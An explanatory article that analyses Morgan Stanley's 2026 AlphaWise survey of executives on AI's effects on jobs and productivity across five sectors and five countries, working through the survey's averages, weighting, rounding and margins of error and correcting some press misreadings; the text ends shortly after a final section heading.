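# AI, productivity and jobs by sector in Morgan Stanley's 2026 survey

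## What did Morgan Stanley survey, and whom did it ask?

In early 2026 the US investment bank Morgan Stanley published a survey of executives in five sectors about AI's effects on jobs and productivity. The sectors averaged a 4% net loss of jobs and an 11.5% gain in productivity, with the largest productivity gain in health care and the smallest in real estate, according to the bank's public summary, *AI’s Impact Accelerates* (2026). Car makers and their suppliers reported a net loss of 10% of their jobs to AI over 12 months, after allowing for new hires, while real estate companies reported a net gain of 1%.

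Morgan Stanley advises companies, trades securities and supplies research to investors. AlphaWise, an in-house unit on the research side, ran the survey. The bank launched AlphaWise in 2008 to do customized market research for hedge fund managers and other clients, according to Daily Research News Online's *Banks Add 'Alternative' Research (That's Us)* (2008). By 2021 the unit was part of the research division and worked with the bank's investment analysts across more than 80 sectors, according to Morgan Stanley's job advertisement *Consumer Insights and Survey Analyst / Associate* (2021). Besides running surveys, it used web research and data visualization during the Covid-19 outbreak, according to WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley’s AlphaWise Uses Alt Data to Track Coronavirus*.

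In another job advertisement, Morgan Stanley says the unit aims to help analysts form "differentiated opinions on stocks". AlphaWise's readers mostly want to know which companies' profits will rise, while a statistical office would want to know how many jobs an economy has lost. The public summary ends with advice to investors, including a suggestion to watch staffing and education companies that might gain from retraining.

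AlphaWise surveyed 935 corporate executives. Companies qualified only if they had used AI for at least a year, and most had used it for more than two, according to *AI at Work*, a podcast episode by Rachel Fletcher (2026), who co-authored the survey. The sample therefore has no companies without AI for comparison, and Fletcher calls the results "likely the most significant downside case" for jobs.

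"Using AI" covers a wide range of activities in this survey. The American companies most often gave their goals as higher productivity, more personal dealings with customers and faster insight from data. Their common uses included search, content generation, virtual agents and dashboards, though dashboards count as AI only under a fairly broad definition. A company that had used AI for more than two years by the end of 2025 must have started by 2023, probably with rather different tools from the ones it had by the end of 2025.

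The questions on jobs and productivity covered the 12 months before the survey. The bank published the results in mid-January 2026, so this period was roughly calendar year 2025.

The survey covered companies of every size. *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a longer report from the bank's research division, sorts them into six bands, from 1 to 49 employees up to more than 10,000. The public summary doesn't break down the 935 executives by sector or country. If they were split evenly across five sectors and five countries, each sector would have 187 executives, and a single sector in one country, such as German transportation, would have about 37. In a simple average of 37 companies, one company that had halved its staff would move the result by more than a percentage point, so the averages for whole sectors are more reliable than any finer breakdown.

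HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows* reports that "nearly 1,000 businesses" took part, but Morgan Stanley counted executives. The article's figure assumes one executive per company, which may well be right.

### The five sectors

Morgan Stanley chose sectors where its analysts thought AI could create the most value. The sector names match industry groups in the Global Industry Classification Standard, which the index companies MSCI and S&P use to sort listed shares. A group's contents do not always match the everyday meaning of its name. The examples below are companies that Byrd and colleagues place in each group.

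| Sector | Full name of the group | Kinds of company | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autos | Automobiles & components | Car makers, parts suppliers | Hyundai Motor |
| Health care | Health care equipment & services | Health insurers, hospitals, other care providers, device makers | UnitedHealth, CVS Health, Apollo Hospitals, Intuitive Surgical |
| Real estate | Real estate management & development | Developers, brokers, property managers | KE Holdings, China Resources Mixc Lifestyle |
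| Transportation | Transportation | Freight companies, airlines, railways, ride-hailing | Uber, Grab, DSV |
| Staples retail | Consumer staples distribution & retail | Supermarkets, food wholesalers, drugstores | Walmart |

These are large listed companies that show what each group covers. They are not a list of participants, whom Morgan Stanley does not name.

The press labels are most misleading for health care. A Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal shortened the group's name to "health-care equipment", and Logos Press' *Morgan Stanley* uses "medical device". Either label would make a reader think of companies that make scanners and pacemakers. The group includes some manufacturers, such as Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, but it also includes UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States; CVS, which owns an insurer as well as its pharmacies; and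 Apollo, an Indian hospital chain. Much of the work in such companies is clerical. Byrd and colleagues quote UnitedHealth telling investors about its gains from AI in claims coding, the job of turning a patient's treatment into the codes that determine payment. Drug makers are in a separate group.

Bloomberg's label for the supermarket group, "consumer staples and retail", is similarly misleading, because food and drink makers belong to a separate group, and so do sellers of clothes and other non-essentials, including eBay and the British clothing chain Next. Real estate is also narrower than it sounds, because it excludes real estate investment trusts, which own buildings and pass most of the rent on to shareholders.

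It is less clear how AlphaWise assigned a private firm with 30 employees to a sector under a scheme designed for listed shares. The executives most likely picked their own industry from a list, which would make the sector boundaries a little less precise than the official names suggest.

### What counted as a lost job

AlphaWise recorded what happened to each company's positions under seven categories: no change, eliminated, not backfilled, new hires, retrained, redeployed and other. The job figures include three of these categories.

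An *eliminated* position is one that the company says it removed because of AI. A position *not backfilled* is one that the company kept empty because of AI after its holder left, perhaps to retire or take another job. *New hires* are people the company took on. Morgan Stanley refers to "hiring due to AI" when describing the American results, so the term seems to mean only recruitment connected with AI, although the bank does not say so explicitly in its summary.

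*Net job loss* is the number of positions eliminated or not backfilled, minus new hires, as a percentage of positions. British companies, for example, eliminated or did not backfill 23% of positions and made new hires equal to 15%, for a net loss of 8%. Retrained and redeployed workers are not counted, since they stay with the company.

The *productivity gain* is the executive's own estimate of how much AI raised the company's net productivity over the same 12 months. Morgan Stanley does not explain in the summary what "net" subtracts, or whether executives were meant to consider output per hour, sales per employee or a looser measure. Two companies with identical results could easily have given different numbers, and executives who had approved the spending on AI had some reason to judge it favorably.

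Some news reports mistook these figures for counts of layoffs. Logos Press reported that 23% of employees in the UK "were laid off in 2025", but the 23% is the British total for both eliminated positions and those not backfilled, and nobody loses a job when an employer decides not to replace someone who has retired. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount* calls the same 23% "jobs lost", which is closer but could still be read as meaning that 23% of workers were dismissed. Even Fletcher refers to both kinds of position as "job cuts" in the podcast.

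Across all the countries surveyed, companies eliminated 11% of positions and left another 12% unfilled, so more than half of the gross reduction came from not replacing people. Some of the 11% may not have been layoffs either, because a company can abolish a post that is already vacant. HRreview accurately described this as a quiet shrinkage in which headcount falls as people leave. The distinction may be little comfort to someone looking for a first job, since an unfilled post is one fewer to apply for, but unfilled posts and dismissals show up differently in official statistics.

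### Five publications and a missing country

Morgan Stanley published the full research note on its survey, "AI Adoption and the Future of Work: Survey Results Highlight Surprising Depth of Impact", on 15 January 2026. The note is for clients, who get the bank's research through an online portal and in some cases through outside vendors. The bank shared the study with Bloomberg, which reported on it on 26 January. Bloomberg's article focused on Britain, which had the worst job figures of any country in the survey, and other British coverage did too.

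The public summary, which gives the figure of 935 executives, followed on 5 February. Byrd and colleagues published their report, also public, on 11 February. It adds results by country, by company size and, for the UK and Germany together, by sector. Fletcher's podcast appeared on 20 February. Readers who are not clients have to piece together the survey from these later accounts.

Most of the 11 February report concerns a different survey. In December 2025 the bank asked its own stock analysts about roughly 3,600 companies they follow, including whether they expected AI to change the size of each company's workforce over the next one to two years. The analysts expected 37% of the European companies to shrink their workforces. That figure is a forecast by outsiders about listed companies, while the AlphaWise results are what executives said had already happened at their own companies. The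 two are easy to confuse because the report includes both, and a couple of the charts of analysts' forecasts have AlphaWise's name in the source line.

The public accounts also differ on which countries took part. Morgan Stanley's summary of 5 February lists the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. Byrd and colleagues and Fletcher both add the UK, and Bloomberg had already led with the British results in January. ITPro reports at length on British companies, although its list of the countries surveyed omits the UK.

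AlphaWise clearly surveyed British companies, and the headline averages appear to include them. Byrd and colleagues give net job losses of 8% in the UK, 7% in Japan and 4% each in Germany and Australia, against a net gain of 2% in the United States. A simple average of all five is a loss of 4.2%, which rounds to the published 4%. Without the UK it is 3.25%, which would round to 3%. For new hires, the average is 18.2% with the UK and 19% without it, and the published figure is 18%. The bank may have weighted the countries differently, so these calculations are not proof, but Byrd and colleagues also describe the 4% as the average for all five countries. Later in the year, after a second survey covering five other sectors, the bank again compared Britain's 8% with an all-country average of 4% in the earlier "Wave 1", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced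 Labour Shock*.

The summary itself contains a hint that its list of countries is a mistake. Morgan Stanley writes that the biggest negative effects are expected in Europe, which would be strange if Germany were the only European country in the survey, because Germany's 4% loss was no worse than the average and well below Japan's 7%.

Morgan Stanley does not say publicly that the figure of 935 covers all five countries, but press counts suggest that it does. *'What will our kids do?'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article for Fortune, describes a survey of "roughly 1,000 executives across five countries", and an HRreview article about Britain gives the number as "nearly 1,000 businesses". If 935 covered only four countries, adding a British sample of average size would bring the total to about 1,170, which is too high to fit HRreview's description. Most likely, 935 is the five-country total and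 someone at the bank left the UK off the list of countries.

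## How do the 4% job loss and the 11.5% productivity gain add up?

The published job figures do not quite add up. According to Morgan Stanley, companies eliminated 11% of positions because of AI, left another 12% unfilled and made new hires equal to 18%. That would be a net loss of 5%, but the bank reports 4%.

Rounding is enough to explain the missing point. Each of the three figures could be up to half a point too high or too low, so the net loss could be anywhere from 3.5% to 6.5%. For example, if companies eliminated 10.8% of positions, left 11.6% unfilled and hired 18.2%, those figures would round to 11, 12 and 18, but the net loss would be 4.2%, which rounds to 4%.

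The formula reproduces the net job loss in the bank's second survey. Pound Sterling Live reports that companies in that survey eliminated 12% of positions, did not backfill 15% and made new hires equal to 22%. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives a net loss of 5%, the figure the bank gave.

On the printed figures, a company with 1,000 positions would eliminate 110, leave 120 empty and hire 180 people, finishing the year with 950. On the unrounded figures suggested above, it would lose 224 positions, hire 182 people and finish with 958. The change in headcount is fairly small and leaves out most of this movement. Companies also retrained 27% of their employees on average, which would be 270 people here, but retraining doesn't change headcount.

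The result depends heavily on what executives counted as a new hire. If 150 people resigned from the company during the year and it replaced them all, its headcount would not change, but an executive who counted the replacements as new hires would report a net gain of 15%. If some executives included ordinary replacements along with AI-related hires, the true net loss was larger than 4%. Executives could also have overstated the loss by attributing to AI vacancies they would have left open anyway.

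### The UK and the United States

Byrd and colleagues give the same calculation for each country, with eliminated and unfilled positions already combined into one figure, called the gross loss below. The last row of the table is a simple average of the five countries, added for comparison.

| Country | Gross loss (eliminated or not backfilled), % | New hires, % | Net job loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
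| United States | 17 | 19 | -2 (a gain) |
| UK | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Germany | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Australia | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Simple average | 22.4 | 18.2 | 4.2 |

The UK had a net job loss of 8% and the United States had a net gain of 2%, a difference of ten percentage points. Six of those points come from the UK's higher gross job loss (23%, compared with 17% in the United States), and the other four come from its lower hiring.

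Fletcher puts more emphasis on hiring, attributing the British result mainly to low hiring and the American gain to hiring related to AI. Her explanation works well for the UK in comparison with Germany, Japan and Australia, where the gross loss was almost the same. If British companies had hired at the German rate, their net loss would have been 3%, slightly smaller than Germany's.

That explanation works less well for the United States. American companies made new hires equal to 19% of positions, one percentage point less than companies in Germany and Australia, which both had net losses. The United States stands out because its companies lost far fewer positions to begin with. With a gross loss of 24%, they would have reported a net loss of 5% despite their hiring. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that British companies cut or did not refill about a quarter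 of their roles, "similar to peers in other countries", which is true of three of the four other countries but not of the United States.

British companies may have had reasons to hire less that had little to do with AI. Fletcher mentions higher labor costs and rising unemployment among young workers, and Bloomberg points to large increases in the minimum wage and in employers' national insurance contributions, a tax on wages. A company that has stopped recruiting because staff have become more expensive will also have few AI-related hires to report. Productivity does not seem to explain the gap, since British and American executives reported nearly the same gains.

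The UK's last place in the table is less certain than its gap with the United States. Only one point separates it from Japan, and with perhaps 190 executives surveyed in each country, a few different answers could have reversed the order. The bank has not published margins of error for any of these figures.

### Why 4% is not a share of all jobs

The published numbers suggest that the 4% average does not give more weight to countries with more workers. If so, it does not mean that AI removed 4% of the jobs in these five sectors, though Fletcher's phrase "a net 4 percent global job loss" can easily be read that way.

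The United States employs roughly as many people as the other four countries combined. If it made up half of the average and the others shared the rest equally, the net loss would be about 1.9% and the gross loss about 20%. The published figures are a net loss of 4% and, even after allowing for rounding, a gross loss of at least 22%. If the other four countries counted equally, the United States must have made up between 16% and 26% of the average to produce those figures, which is consistent with an equal share of 20%.

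So the five countries probably counted about equally, which would give Australia about as much weight as the United States despite its smaller workforce. This is an inference from rounded numbers, because the bank does not publicly explain its weighting. It may have averaged the five national results, or pooled all the answers after interviewing a similar number of executives in each country.

Company size raises the same problem. If a company with 10,000 employees loses 10% of its jobs and one with 50 employees gains 2%, the simple average is a loss of 4%, but together they have lost 999 of their 10,050 jobs, or nearly 10%. If the large company instead gains 2% and the small one loses 10%, the simple average is still a loss of 4%, but together they have added 195 jobs. Morgan Stanley's public accounts do not show whether it gave larger companies more weight within each country. This matters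 because the results differed by size, with the smallest companies reporting a net gain.

Turning answers from companies into a share of all jobs takes several more steps. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) did this with a survey of 734 financial executives in the United States. They adjusted the sample to match the census mix of sectors and company sizes, weighted each company by its number of employees, and applied the results to official employment totals for each sector. The executives' answers implied that AI would reduce employment in 2026 by about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000. This forecast covers all American business, including companies that don't use AI, so it can't be compared directly with Morgan Stanley's 4%.

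Averages across countries are hard to interpret even in surveys that weight replies more carefully. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia with the help of central banks. They gave larger employers more weight in three of the four countries, but weighted each country by its number of replies when they combined them. Germany, with about 2,500 firms, therefore counted for more than the United States, whose survey gets about 1,000 replies a month.

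Morgan Stanley's 4% figure is best read as the average job loss reported by executives at companies already using AI, with five countries of very different sizes counting about equally. Even with better weights, it would not be a share of all jobs, because the sample leaves out companies that don't use AI and those too new to qualify.

### What is behind the 11.5%

Companies' answers varied widely around the 11.5% average. According to Morgan Stanley, nearly half reported a productivity gain of 1% to 10%, about a third reported 11% to 20%, and 14% reported more than 20%. The remaining 5% or so presumably saw no gain, saw a fall or could not say.

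These shares fit an average gain of 11.5% only if the top group's gains were large. If companies in the two lower ranges averaged the midpoints, 5.5% and 15.5%, and the remaining 5% of companies gained nothing, the top group would need an average gain of about 27%. That group, one company in seven, would then account for nearly a third of the overall average. The company in the middle of the ranking would have reported a gain of about 10%, so the average slightly overstates the typical company's gain.

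The 11.5% productivity gain also seems to be an average that counts each country equally. The bank has published productivity figures for every country except Germany, and Germany's gain would have to be about 9% for a simple average to reach 11.5%. That would be the lowest of the five, which matches the bank's statement that Germany ranked last. It would also put the average for Germany and the UK between 10% and 11%, the range that Fletcher gives for Europe.

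It is not clear whether AlphaWise asked executives for an exact percentage or offered them a list of ranges. If it used ranges, calculating an average requires choosing a number to represent "more than 20%", and raising that number from 25% to 35% would add 1.4 percentage points to the average. Yotzov and colleagues count every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so their survey could not have produced an average of 11.5% whatever the executives answered. Baslandze and colleagues count every gain above 10% as 15%. Some of the difference between surveys of AI and productivity could therefore come from how they convert ranges into numbers.

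The undefined "net" in "net productivity" is a bigger uncertainty. If an AI tool saves a claims department ten hours a week but staff spend three of them checking its work, "net" might mean the other seven. It might also mean the gain after subtracting the cost of the software, or the overall result for a company where some departments sped up and others slowed down. The bank's summary uses both "net productivity" and "productivity" for the same 11.5%, which suggests that "net" may not have had a very precise meaning.

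Yotzov and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by asking executives how AI had affected the volume of sales per employee. Executives can still misestimate that figure, but they are all estimating the same thing.

### Did the companies produce more?

If the 11.5% is the gain in output per worker, a company with 4% fewer workers would produce about 7% more than before (0.96 × 1.115 ≈ 1.07). On this reading, companies used most of their productivity gain to increase output and a smaller part to reduce staff.

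Economists use this kind of calculation. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years and reduce employment by 0.7%, from which the researchers derived an increase in output of about 0.8%. The printed figures give 0.7%, so rounding probably explains the difference here too. Their calculation uses a stated definition of productivity, which Morgan Stanley's public figures lack.

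The 7% is only an illustration, and it depends on how productivity is defined and when the jobs were lost. If executives meant that AI had raised their company's total output by 11.5%, then output per worker rose by about 16%, because fewer people produced it. If a company instead raised output per worker by 11.5% and shed 4% of its jobs evenly over the year, it had on average only about 2% fewer workers and would have produced about 9% more.

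Multiplying one average by the other is also a problem, because the companies with the largest productivity gains may not have been the ones that lost the most jobs, and a large company's output matters more to the total than a small one's. A proper estimate would require each company's individual answers, to calculate its change in output before adding up the results.

Even with those answers, executives' estimates of productivity may not match their companies' sales. Baslandze and colleagues tested this by asking the same executives how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied productivity gain, which averaged 0.6% in 2025. The gain executives reported directly was three times as large, averaging 1.8%, according to the paper's *AI Survey Appendix*.

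Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delay. A company may work faster or make a better product well before its revenue rises, and staff spend part of their time learning the new tools. They find some support in the executives' forecasts, since the implied gains for 2026 were close to those reported for 2025. But this support is fairly weak because the forecasts come from the same executives who reported the gains, and they may overestimate what AI has done for them.

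Applying the same ratio to Morgan Stanley's survey would cut the 11.5% gain to a little under 4%. Combined with a 4% loss of jobs, that would leave output almost unchanged. There is no particular reason to expect the ratio to carry over to a different group of companies in five countries, but plausible estimates of output growth range from almost zero to more than 10%. Narrowing that range would require sales or output figures from the companies, which the bank's public accounts of the survey do not include.

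## Which sectors lost the most and the fewest jobs?

Autos had the largest average net job loss in Morgan Stanley's first survey, both across all five countries and across the UK and Germany alone. Real estate did best across the five countries, with a small net gain, while transportation did best in the UK and Germany, with the smallest net loss.

| Place in the ranking | All five countries | UK and Germany only |
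|---|---|---|
| Largest net loss | Autos: 10% | Autos: 13% |
| Middle | Staples retail, health care and transportation: about 3.7% on average (estimate) | Staples retail, health care and real estate: 6% to 7% each |
| Best result | Real estate: a net gain of 1% | Transportation: a net loss of 3% |

The European figures come from Byrd and colleagues. For the five countries together, Morgan Stanley states figures only for autos and real estate. It shows the other three sectors only in a chart, so the table gives an estimate of their average.

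These percentages do not show which sector lost the most jobs. American hospitals employ several times as many people as the country's car and parts makers, so a smaller percentage loss in health care could easily mean more lost jobs.

### Estimating the three sectors in the middle

If the five sectors are weighted equally, an average loss of 4% means their losses add up to 20 percentage points. Autos lost 10% and real estate gained 1%, so the other three sectors' losses must add up to 11 points, an average of about 3.7% each. Because the published figures are rounded, that average could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 4.8%.

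That is consistent with losses of 4%, 4% and 3%, but also with losses of 7%, 3% and 1%. None of the three sectors can have lost more than autos, and none seems to have gained jobs, since *AI adoption brings productivity gains and job cuts*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, describes real estate as the only sector with a net gain.

The European results don't quite fit the assumption that the sectors were equal in size. The simple average of the five European sector results is a loss of about 7.1%, while that of the UK (8%) and Germany (4%) is 6%. Both averages cover the same companies, so they should match if the sectors and the two countries were equally represented. Rounding could explain the gap only if almost every figure was off in the direction needed to produce it. More likely the groups differed in size, perhaps with fewer executives from autos than from other sectors,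 or more from Britain than from Germany.

If autos had only half as many executives as each of the other sectors, the European sector average would fall to about 6.4%, much closer to the country average. The estimate for the three middle sectors across all five countries would rise from 3.7% to 4.7%. The estimate could therefore be wrong by about a percentage point, but the average for the three sectors would still be between the figures for autos and real estate.

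### Real estate did well only outside Europe

Real estate companies in the UK and Germany had a net job loss of 6% to 7%, yet the sector had a net gain of 1% across all five countries, so real estate jobs in the United States, Japan and Australia must have grown substantially. If countries count equally, a 1% average requires the five national results to total 5 percentage points. The UK and Germany together lost about 13 points, so the other three countries must have gained 18, an average of about 6% each. Because the figures are rounded, that average could be between 4.5% and 7.5%.

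The same calculation gives a very different result for autos. An average loss of 10% across five countries adds up to 50 percentage points, of which the UK and Germany account for 26. The other three countries must have averaged a loss of 8%. Car makers and their suppliers were cutting jobs in both groups of countries, though somewhat faster in Europe.

Companies in the United States, Japan and Australia had an average net job loss of 3% across all sectors, but real estate companies there had an average net gain of about 6%. In Europe, real estate did about as badly as other sectors. Morgan Stanley has not published real estate results for individual countries, so the 6% average could come from similar results in all three countries or a very large gain in one. The United States is the most likely source of the gain because it was the only one of the three with a net gain across all sectors.

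The 1% job gain in real estate is an average across five countries. The sector did not add jobs in the two European countries, Britain and Germany.

### How transportation became the "least affected" sector

The ranking that showed transportation as the sector least affected by AI covered only the UK and Germany. Some news summaries in late February 2026 reported it next to the five-country averages of 4% and 11.5%, so readers would probably assume that it covered all five countries.

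The most likely origin is Fletcher's podcast of 20 February. She introduces her sector results as European, then compares the 13% loss in autos with the sector's 10% global average. After a remark on weak car sales, she says, "Transportation was least affected at 3 percent". This sentence starts a new paragraph in the transcript, while the word "Europe" and the global figure for autos are in the paragraph before, so someone skimming for a sector ranking could easily miss that the 3% is for Europe.

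Byrd and colleagues had been more explicit nine days earlier, specifying "UK + Germany" when they introduced the same ranking. But the passage is in a long report's chapter on European shares, where few people would look for a result about jobs.

Fortune also covered Morgan Stanley's work that week. *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won't let you retire early* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the new job titles the bank expects, such as chief AI officer, and the improving profit margins of companies that use AI. Similar lines in the summaries may have come from this article. But it contains no job figures by sector, so the claim about transportation must have come from somewhere else.

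If the HealthManagement.org article is correct that real estate was the only sector with a gain, transportation did not also rank best in the five-country results. After a 3% loss in the UK and Germany, it would have needed an average gain of nearly 4% in the United States, Japan and Australia just to match real estate's 1% gain. If transportation companies outside Europe also lost 3%, the sector's five-country loss would be 3%, a little better than the estimated average for the middle group.

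The mistake matters most for American readers. The United States is one of the five countries in the full ranking but isn't in the European one, so the European ranking contains no evidence about American truckers, airline staff or warehouse workers.

### How much of the ranking could be chance?

The bank has not published margins of error, but a rough estimate of each sector's sample size can serve as a substitute. If the executives were split evenly among the sectors, each sector had about 187 answers in the five-country ranking and about 75 in the European one.

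The calculation also depends on how much companies in the same sector differ. A standard deviation of 20 percentage points is a reasonable guess. With that spread, about two-thirds of companies in a sector with an average loss of 4% would have reported between a 24% loss and a 16% gain. The 95% margin of error for a sector's average is then about 2.9 points across the five countries (1.96 × 20 / √187) and about 4.5 points in Europe, where there were 75 answers.

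The gap between two sectors is less certain than either sector's average, because both averages could be off. The margin of error for a gap is about 4.1 points across five countries and 6.4 in Europe. These margins are too small when the highest and lowest of five sectors are picked after seeing the results, because there are ten possible pairs and one may well show a large gap by chance. Tukey's range test, a standard method for comparing several averages at once, raises the margins to about 5.6 and 8.9 points.

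| Comparison | Gap in points | Larger than the margin for a single pair? | Larger than the margin for all ten pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries: autos and real estate | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Five countries: autos and a sector with a 3.7% loss | 6.3 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Five countries: real estate and a sector with a 3.7% loss | 4.7 | Yes, narrowly | No |
| UK and Germany: autos and transportation | 10 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
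| UK and Germany: autos and a sector with a 6.5% loss | 6.5 | Borderline | No |
| UK and Germany: transportation and a sector with a 6.5% loss | 3.5 | No | No |

Autos seems to have lost a larger share of its jobs than real estate across the five countries, and a larger share than transportation in Europe. The evidence that transportation did best in Europe is much weaker, because the 3.5-point gap between it and the next sectors is about what one would expect from chance.

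The 1% gain in real estate is also too small to distinguish from no change. With a margin of error of about 2.9 points, the true result could be anywhere from a 2% loss to a 4% gain. In Europe, the 3% loss in transportation could be anything from a 7.5% loss to a 1.5% gain.

Real estate lost about 6.5% of its jobs in the UK and Germany and gained about 6% elsewhere. This contrast has to be worked out from other figures, but it is one of the firmer results, because the gap of 12.5 points is well above the margin of error of about 5.9. The auto sector lost 13% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, a gap within that margin. Fletcher correctly reports the average losses as 13% in Europe and 10% globally, but this is weak evidence that European car makers were doing worse than others.

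These comparisons depend on the assumed standard deviation. The 20 points used here may be too low, because headcount at small companies can change a lot in a year (a firm with ten employees that hires three has grown by 30%). Treated as a single comparison, the gap between autos and real estate across the five countries would remain statistically significant with a standard deviation of up to about 54 points. The European gap between autos and transportation would remain significant only up to about 31.

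Margins of error cover only chance, and the sectors may also have contained different kinds of company. Byrd and colleagues found a net job loss of 15% at companies with 501 to 1,000 employees and a net gain of 4% at those with fewer than 50, a difference of 19 points. If one sector's share of executives in the 501-to-1,000 band were 20 percentage points higher than another's, and its share in the smallest band 20 points lower, this alone would make its result almost four points worse. That could account for most of the estimated gap between real estate and the middle sectors. It could hardly explain the whole 11-point gap between real estate and autos, since well over half of the executives would have to differ in this way.

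The mix of countries could have a similar but smaller effect. A sector with a fifth more British and a fifth fewer American executives would look two points worse. The bank could settle much of this, without identifying anyone, by publishing the number of answers for each sector by country and company size.

### Which workers lost positions, and which got retraining

Across experience levels, Morgan Stanley found the highest rates of eliminated and unfilled positions among early-career employees, whom it describes as having no previous experience. Workers with two to ten years of experience had the highest rates of retraining and redeployment (moving to a different role in the same company).

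The bank calls the retraining result consistent across sectors and regions but does not explicitly say the same of the cuts. The cuts may therefore have been heaviest among early-career workers on average but not in every sector. The text of the bank's summary also gives no percentages for the experience groups, so the difference between early-career workers and everyone else could be small or large.

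In Britain, however, Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that the early-career jobs most at risk were those asking for two to five years of experience. Those are not jobs for people with no experience, and the range falls within the two-to-ten-year group that got the most retraining.

Perhaps Britain was an exception, or the bank used "early-career" for more than one group. The same group could also have high rates of both cuts and retraining if AI affected most of its positions. For example, a company might cut a team of junior analysts from ten to seven and train the remaining seven to check an AI system's output.

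The second survey had a similar overlap. According to Pound Sterling Live, employees with less than ten years of experience were the most exposed to positions being eliminated or left unfilled, while companies expected candidates with two to ten years to be the most attractive hires over the following year. The two-to-ten-year range is probably too broad to be very useful here, because someone with two years of experience may have more in common with a new graduate than with a colleague who has nine.

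Retraining was the most common outcome in the first survey, at 27% of employees. Companies redeployed another 16%. Together, these two groups were nearly twice as large as the 23% of positions that companies eliminated or did not backfill. Another 15% of positions did not change.

The 27% retrained seems to be a share of all positions, including those filled by new hires. The survey's seven categories add up to 101%, or 100% allowing for rounding, which suggests that executives counted each position in only one category. Excluding people hired during the year, companies retrained about a third of the employees they started with. The same adjustment would raise the average net job loss from 4% to about 5% of the original workforce and make the losses in other results slightly larger.

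Retraining also varied with company size. Byrd and colleagues report rates of 34% in companies with fewer than 50 employees and 31% in those with more than 10,000, but only 19% in those with 250 to 500. The smallest companies made few cuts, while the largest eliminated or did not backfill about a quarter of their positions despite retraining at nearly the same rate.

Morgan Stanley's summary does not define retraining. Learning a new occupation over six months would count, and so might an afternoon's course on using a chatbot. The very low share of unchanged positions suggests that many executives interpreted the term broadly. It is much more plausible that most employees got some new software and a training session than that AI substantially changed 85% of positions in a single year.

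## Which sectors reported the largest productivity gains?

Health care reported the largest average productivity gain in the first survey and real estate the smallest, according to Morgan Stanley. The gap between them was probably less than two percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The text of Morgan Stanley's February summary names the highest and lowest sectors but gives no percentages. The bank published those in August 2026, in a chart in *Governance and AI Adoption*, a report on how company boards oversee AI. The chart shows average gains of between 8.2% and 12.3% for ten sectors, the original five and the five from the second survey. The report's text doesn't match the averages to sectors, so the matches below were calculated rather than read from the chart's labels.

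The five highest values in the chart (12.3%, 12.0%, 11.5%, 11.0% and 10.6%) probably belong to the first survey, if the sectors counted about equally. They average 11.48%, which rounds to that survey's overall average of 11.5%. Any other five would average 11.44% or less, which rounds to 11.4% at most.

Health care would then have gained 12.3% and real estate 10.6%. Autos, transportation and staples retail would have gained 11.0%, 11.5% and 12.0% in some order. Morgan Stanley lists staples retail among the groups with higher averages, so that sector is more likely to have gained 11.5% or 12.0% than 11.0%.

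According to the August report, AlphaWise conducted the 935 interviews across all five countries, including the UK, in October 2025. The 12 months that executives described therefore ran from about October 2024 to October 2025, a little earlier than the January publication date suggests.

### How much do the sectors really differ?

The 1.7-point gap between health care and real estate means little because companies within each sector differ so much. The spread of answers described earlier implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 percentage points.

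With about 187 executives in each sector, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.8 points for the gap between two sectors and about 2.5 points for the gap between the highest and lowest of five sectors. Even if AI had raised productivity equally in every sector, samples of this size would typically produce a gap of about 1.5 points between the highest and lowest.

So the ranking is very weak evidence that health care companies gained more from AI than real estate companies did. Morgan Stanley seems to agree, describing the gains as "broadly similar across industry groups".

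One reason for the similarity may be that much of the gain came from work that every sector does. The bank lists customer service, marketing, operations and supply chains, sales and human resources as common areas of improvement, and it found much the same areas in both surveys. Among American companies in the second survey, 59% reported improvements in IT and software development, 50% in customer service, 46% in marketing and only 23% in engineering.

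Another possible explanation is that many executives were guessing. An executive who believed AI had helped but hadn't measured the gain could easily have answered 10% in any of the five sectors.

### Productivity by country

The differences between countries are larger. The table compares each country's productivity gain with its net job loss.

| Country | Productivity gain | Net job loss |
|---|---|---|
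| Australia | 14% | 4% |
| Japan | 12% | 7% |
| UK | 11.5% | 8% |
| United States | 10.8% | -2% (a gain) |
| Germany | About 9% (estimate) | 4% |

The figures for Australia and Japan come from Byrd and colleagues, the American figure from Fletcher, and the British figure from press reports in January.

Germany's figure is the earlier estimate, which assumes that the countries count equally. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be between about 8% and 10.5%.

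The match with Fletcher's 10% to 11% for Europe supports that assumption, but it doesn't show how the UK and Germany differ. Given the other three countries' gains, the two would have to average about 10.4% however their total was divided. Fletcher may have meant 10% for Germany and 11% for the UK, in which case the British figure in the press would be slightly too high.

Australia's lead over Germany is at least 3.5 points on any of these readings, well above the margin of error even after adjusting for having picked the highest and lowest of five countries. This makes it more reliable than any difference in the sector ranking. It is harder to tell whether Australian companies actually gained more from AI, because executives in one country may give more generous estimates than those in another.

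Smaller productivity gains did not consistently go with job growth. Australia had the largest gain and Germany the smallest, and both had a net job loss of 4%. The United States, the only country to add jobs, had a smaller gain than Japan or the UK.

### How AI could raise output per worker

Morgan Stanley has not said publicly which tasks produced the gain in each sector. The best available examples are large listed companies' own claims to investors, which Byrd and colleagues collected from earnings calls and conferences. These claims are not part of the AlphaWise survey.

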